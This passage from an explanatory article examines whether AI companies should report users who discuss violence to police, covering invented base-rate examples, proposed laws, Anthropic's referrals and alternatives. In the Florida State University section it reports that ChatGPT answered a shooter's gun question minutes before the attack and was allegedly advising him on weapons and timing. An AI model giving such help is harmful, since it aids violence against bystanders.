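Companies have to apply a reporting rule without the hindsight we now have about Van Rootselaar, and almost none of the people who write to a chatbot about violence will ever attack anyone. A lower referral threshold would catch more attackers, but it would also send the police to more harmless people. The most promising proposals would have companies report more cases than OpenAI did in 2025, but to trained threat assessors who could check them before anyone called the police.

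### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 users over violent conversations, and 10 of them would go on to attack someone. These numbers and the error rates in the table are invented.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers the company reports, out of 10 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of harmless users it reports | 5% | 20% |
| Number of harmless users it reports | About 500 | About 2,000 |
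| Share of its reports that are correct | 1.6% | Under 0.5% |

More than 98 of every 100 people the strict rule reports are harmless, even though it catches most of the attackers and leaves 95 percent of harmless users alone. This happens because harmless users outnumber attackers by 999 to 1.

The looser rule catches one or two more attackers and reports about 1,500 more harmless people, or between 750 and 1,500 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept this if a report led to a phone call from a counsellor, but fewer would if it brought armed officers to the door. A correct report may also fail to prevent an attack. If police stopped half the attackers they heard about, the looser rule would prevent at most one more attack.

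The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so the example does not show that reporting is futile. If 100 of the 10,000 users were dangerous, about 14 percent of the reports under the strict rule would be correct. The share would be about the same with only 10 dangerous users if reviewers wrongly reported 0.5 percent of harmless users instead of 5 percent. Improving reviewers' accuracy can therefore matter more than changing the threshold. Some of the "harmless" users might be suicidal and benefit from a visit.

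### Real figures

No AI company is known to have published the numbers needed to do this calculation with real data. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in three months but didn't say how many accounts it had flagged or, as Bot Mutiny notes, how many it had banned and paused. A person who knows OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of activity on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so even one in 100,000 would be more than 8,000 people.

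If OpenAI's referrals were only as accurate as the strict rule in the example, about three of the 200 would concern a future attacker. They are probably more accurate, because OpenAI investigates serious cases further before it calls anyone. But the company may not know its error rate, since police do not have to tell it what they found.

There are no good public figures on how many such referrals police could handle either. Two hundred a quarter, spread over several countries, would not overwhelm them, since the United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies. A legal duty to report could produce far more. American companies must by law report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI makes roughly 300 times as many of those reports each month as it makes police referrals. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI says several reports can concern the same user or image, but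 it still suggests that police would need someone to sort the reports first.

### A legal duty to report

Premier Eby has wanted a federal duty to report since March. Danielle Giansante argued for one in May on the website of CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, though the clinic has not adopted her view as policy. She says Parliament left an accountability gap because an AI company sets its own threshold for reporting, decides alone whether a case meets it, and faces no consequences if it is wrong.

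She contrasts this with a proposal from the chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George to ban children under 16 from using AI tools. Such a ban would not address what companies should do about dangerous users, whatever their age, and it would not have covered Van Rootselaar, who was 17 when OpenAI reviewed her account.

In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort (2026) proposes a similar duty for the United States, where no law requires companies to report threats of violence. Companies would report serious threats to a national tipline, and experts would decide whether to inform the police. She thinks this would relieve companies of a decision they are poorly placed to make.

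Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a law requiring AI companies to report users. In his article for CIGI, he accepts that doctors, banks and internet providers must report some things, but argues that AI companies differ because they would have to predict behaviour from fragments of text. A company that faced a penalty for not reporting would report anything ambiguous. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass such a law but told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (Lethbridge Herald, 2026).

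These are good objections to a broad duty to report. A narrower law could cover only users who say they intend to kill someone, and could protect companies that make reasonable mistakes, but it might have missed Van Rootselaar. Van Dort concedes that her own proposal may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether there was a credible, imminent threat. OpenAI says it found no such threat in June 2025, so a law with the same test might have changed only the company's legal risk. Supporters of a duty therefore need to specify the standard for reporting, which matters at least as much as making reporting compulsory.

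### Duties that already exist

Other organizations already have to report some dangers, with very different triggers.

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Internet companies in the United States | Knowledge of child sexual abuse material | A national clearing house, which forwards it to police |
| Banks in Canada | Reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing | FINTRAC, a federal financial intelligence agency |
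| Therapists in California | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police |
| Staff of public schools in Florida | Behaviour that may threaten the school | The school's threat management team |
| Hosting services in the European Union | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities |

The American duty to report child sexual abuse material does not require companies to search for it. According to Van Dort, the largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report what they find.

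Florida's schools offer a closer comparison with AI companies, because they also have to judge whether someone might become violent. After the Parkland shooting, the state required schools to set up threat assessment teams, which include people with expertise in counselling, teaching and law enforcement. The teams can talk to the student, parents and teachers, and find out whether there is a gun at home, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do in June 2025.

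Under three of the five duties, reports go to an intermediary before the police. Therapists report directly, but they know the patient and are trained to assess the threat. The European duty is the only one that requires a company without that knowledge or training to contact the authorities itself.

That duty comes from Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the main reporting law outside Canada that could apply to chatbots. It covers past crimes and likely future ones, and does not require the danger to be imminent. If a user in France had written what Van Rootselaar wrote, the suspicion that some OpenAI employees reportedly had might have been enough to require a report.

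But Article 18 applies only to hosting services, which store information for their users, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT is one. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that it is, partly because it stores what people type. The EU has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The designation does not settle whether Article 18 applies, because the law is ambiguous about whether a search engine is a hosting service.

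European officials are also still working out how to apply the article. The European Commission held a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026, asking which crimes the duty covers and how companies identify the country whose authorities they should notify (*Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions*).

American legislators have mostly concentrated on matters other than police reporting. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the year's bills under headings such as transparency, age verification, harm prevention and liability, but has no main category for police reporting.

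### A lower threshold without a law

Diab would rather have companies improve their rules voluntarily, with help from the police and mental health professionals. Solomon reached an agreement with OpenAI, and Diab wants governments to negotiate similar ones with the other large AI companies.

Threat-assessment experts give a good reason to lower the threshold for reporting users. Mother Jones reports that before many mass shootings, a relative, teacher or co-worker noticed something worrying but knew only part of what was happening and did not share it. Chatbots make this problem worse because usually only the company can see what a person tells a chatbot, while friends may see a threatening post on social media and call someone.

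Companies can change a voluntary threshold quickly, which is useful while nobody knows where it should be. Giansante's objection that companies will favour inaction fits OpenAI's decision in June 2025, but may be less true now. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a user it did not report, while a user who is wrongly reported will rarely have the money or evidence to sue. Companies could therefore start reporting too many people even without a law.

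Lowering the threshold also has no effect on conversations that nobody reviews. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans. OpenAI reserves the right to check these accounts for safety problems but rarely looks at what their users write. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that the accounts are "a total blind spot." One threat assessor told the magazine that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible workplace violence.

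However low the threshold for reporting, a developer can't report someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, because it never receives the conversations. Strict reporting by the big companies might lead some dangerous users to do this.

### What Anthropic and others do

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported at least two users to the police in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases based on press reports.

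On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported him to San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The man later said he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged by September 4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the case "our safeguards process working as intended."

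Waiting from Friday to Tuesday is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Anthropic may not have read the messages until shortly before it called, but in that case its review was slow. The target was also Anthropic's own chief executive, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the company would act to protect a stranger.

About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would attack the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she had told investigators she used Claude like a diary.

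This is the clearest known case of an AI company's report leading to a quick intervention, but it does not prove that the report prevented an attack. Much of the story comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed its role, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The prosecution may also have a problem, because Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, and her lawyer could argue that she did not expect anyone to read her messages to a chatbot.

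She had also allegedly named a target and mentioned a gun, so the case would have met even a strict threshold for reporting. It therefore offers little guidance on whether to report users like Van Rootselaar, whose intentions were apparently less clear.

Anthropic has not published its threshold for reporting users. Brinsa complains that the company's policies explain what it may do but not who decides, how fast, or by what standard. Google's general policy on giving user data to governments allows disclosure when the company reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta promises in the rules for its social networks to cooperate with police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Neither policy sets out a detailed test for chatbot conversations. OpenAI has told the public more about its criteria, though mostly after the shooting.

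### Disclosure before reporting

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues that Canada should first make AI companies publish their safety policies, including their standard for doing more than flagging or banning a user. They would also have to publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

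Geist points out that Solomon needed a meeting with OpenAI's executives just to learn what its policies were. He also worries that the reasoning behind a duty to report AI chats could extend to almost everything anyone writes, because technology companies also carry people's emails, text messages and stored documents.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* similarly warns against starting with a duty to report, because of privacy and Charter concerns. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing the risks, and an independent regulator.

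Disclosure would help, but slowly. If OpenAI had published its threshold in early 2025, experts could have criticized the requirement for imminent planning before Van Rootselaar's case arose. The case would still not have met the threshold unless someone had persuaded the company to change it. Publishing a very detailed threshold could also teach dangerous users what to avoid saying, though a general description or yearly totals would help them little.

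Geist is less convincing when he argues that OpenAI "should be judged based on its processes" and whether it followed them. A company can follow a bad process perfectly, as OpenAI may have done in June 2025.

### The cost to harmless users

Civil libertarians and mental health advocates worry more about the people reported than about the number of reports. Many people use chatbots to talk about feelings they would hide from family or a doctor. Diab expects them to hold back or stop if they think a conversation could bring the police.

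This could hurt people who are not dangerous. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have thoughts about hurting others that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. Someone describing those thoughts at length could look alarming to a reviewer without clinical training. So could a person with psychosis, or a teenager who writes violent stories to cope with bullying. Mistaken reports are therefore likely to do the most harm to people who are already unwell.

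A police visit can be dangerous for a distressed user. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore during a wellness check. The officer said she had approached him with a knife. Few wellness checks end in death, but a company reporting thousands of distressed people a year would have to expect some visits to go badly. Van Dort, who supports a duty to report, accepts that police can startle people and escalate a situation when they arrive.

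The best answer to these objections is that confiding in a chatbot is not always healthy. Andrea Ringrose, a threat-assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she sees "facilitated fixation," in which vulnerable people use chatbots to validate their feelings and build plans they could not have made alone. Leaving such a person alone with the chatbot can also do harm, but this is a better argument for getting them help than for sending the police.

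Michael German, the former FBI agent who warned about false alarms, also believes companies should be liable if their products encourage people to hurt others. These views are compatible because a company can make its chatbot safer without reporting users, and a safer chatbot protects the public even when the company never identifies the dangerous person.

### The Florida State University shooting

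The attack at Florida State University in April 2025 shows why reporting cannot be the only safeguard. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, was a 20-year-old student. The attack killed two people and wounded six, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026).

A local television station, WCTV, obtained his conversations with ChatGPT from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. His last question, about his gun, came about three minutes before the shooting began, and ChatGPT answered it.

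OpenAI says it contacted police about him after the attack. There is no public evidence that anyone at the company had read his conversations before he allegedly opened fire, so a lower referral threshold would not have helped unless the software had also flagged him. His earlier questions could have triggered a flag. When he asked the last one, it was too late for a reviewer to read the chat and reach the police, and only ChatGPT could have responded differently.

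Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on April 21, 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner about weapons, ammunition and when to go to campus. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was "not responsible," according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

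ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would normally have to prove what OpenAI itself knew or intended. Uthmeier's comparison leaves out this step, which is the hardest part of a criminal case. The investigation may be more useful for the documents it produces. Florida has issued subpoenas about OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Those policies would date from around the time of the June 2025 decision on Van Rootselaar, so they could also help explain it.

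Other American prosecutors have also focused on the chatbots' answers. On December 3, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

### Alternatives to calling the police directly

Van Dort proposes that an independent body assess reports before the police receive them. Suppose the company in the invented example used the looser rule and reported about 2,000 harmless users and all 10 attackers to this body. If its experts dismissed 90 percent of the harmless cases and kept nine of the attackers, the police would receive about 209 reports. That is fewer than half as many as under the strict rule, and they would include one more attacker. Still, only about 4 percent of the reports would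 be correct, and the other 200 or so would be about harmless people.

Diab finds this option better than direct reporting, but objects that the experts would see only the same fragments of text as the company. He is right unless they could learn more, and a public body could have legal authority to check whether police had visited a user's home or seized guns there. Van Rootselaar's case is the best argument for such a body, because in June 2025 it would have let one person see both her conversations and her history with police for the first time.

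It would also be intrusive, because a government office would match people's private conversations with their police and perhaps medical records, and most of those people would be harmless. A law could limit this by requiring the experts to read the conversation first, check records only if the conversation worries them, and delete the file if they find nothing. Diab's other objection would remain, because companies would still have to scan millions of conversations to find the cases.

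Some cases could go to a crisis team instead of the police. British Columbia already has teams that respond to calls without officers, made up of a mental health worker and someone with personal experience of mental illness. These teams would be much better than police for a suicidal teenager writing violent stories. But they work only in some communities, and they cannot seize guns. It would be reckless to send a team alone if the user might be armed. A small town like Tumbler Ridge might have to rely on a phone call from a counsellor elsewhere.

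A California bill, AB 1988, proposed pausing some companion chatbot conversations until a person could review them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covers statements that reasonably show an intent to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would direct the user to human help, including a crisis line. If the user made another within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context and documented what to do. Companies would report the number of pauses to the state every year from 2028, according to BillTrack50.

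The bill does not require companies to call the police. Its main advantage is that they could not leave serious cases to software. But the moderator would follow the company's own policy, which could set as high a bar for reporting users as OpenAI's did in June 2025. A pause might also make a person in crisis feel abandoned, particularly if the moderator took hours to respond.

Outside auditors could check companies' thresholds whether or not the law required reporting. They could take a sample of flagged accounts, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which they would have reported. If the assessors often disagreed with the company, its threshold or its training would need improving. Police could also tell the auditors what happened after each referral, which would finally give a rough figure for false positives.

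Missed attackers would be harder to count, because a company learns that it should have reported someone only if that person later attacks and somebody connects the attack to the account. Auditors should therefore spend much of their time on users the company banned but did not report, the group that included Van Rootselaar.
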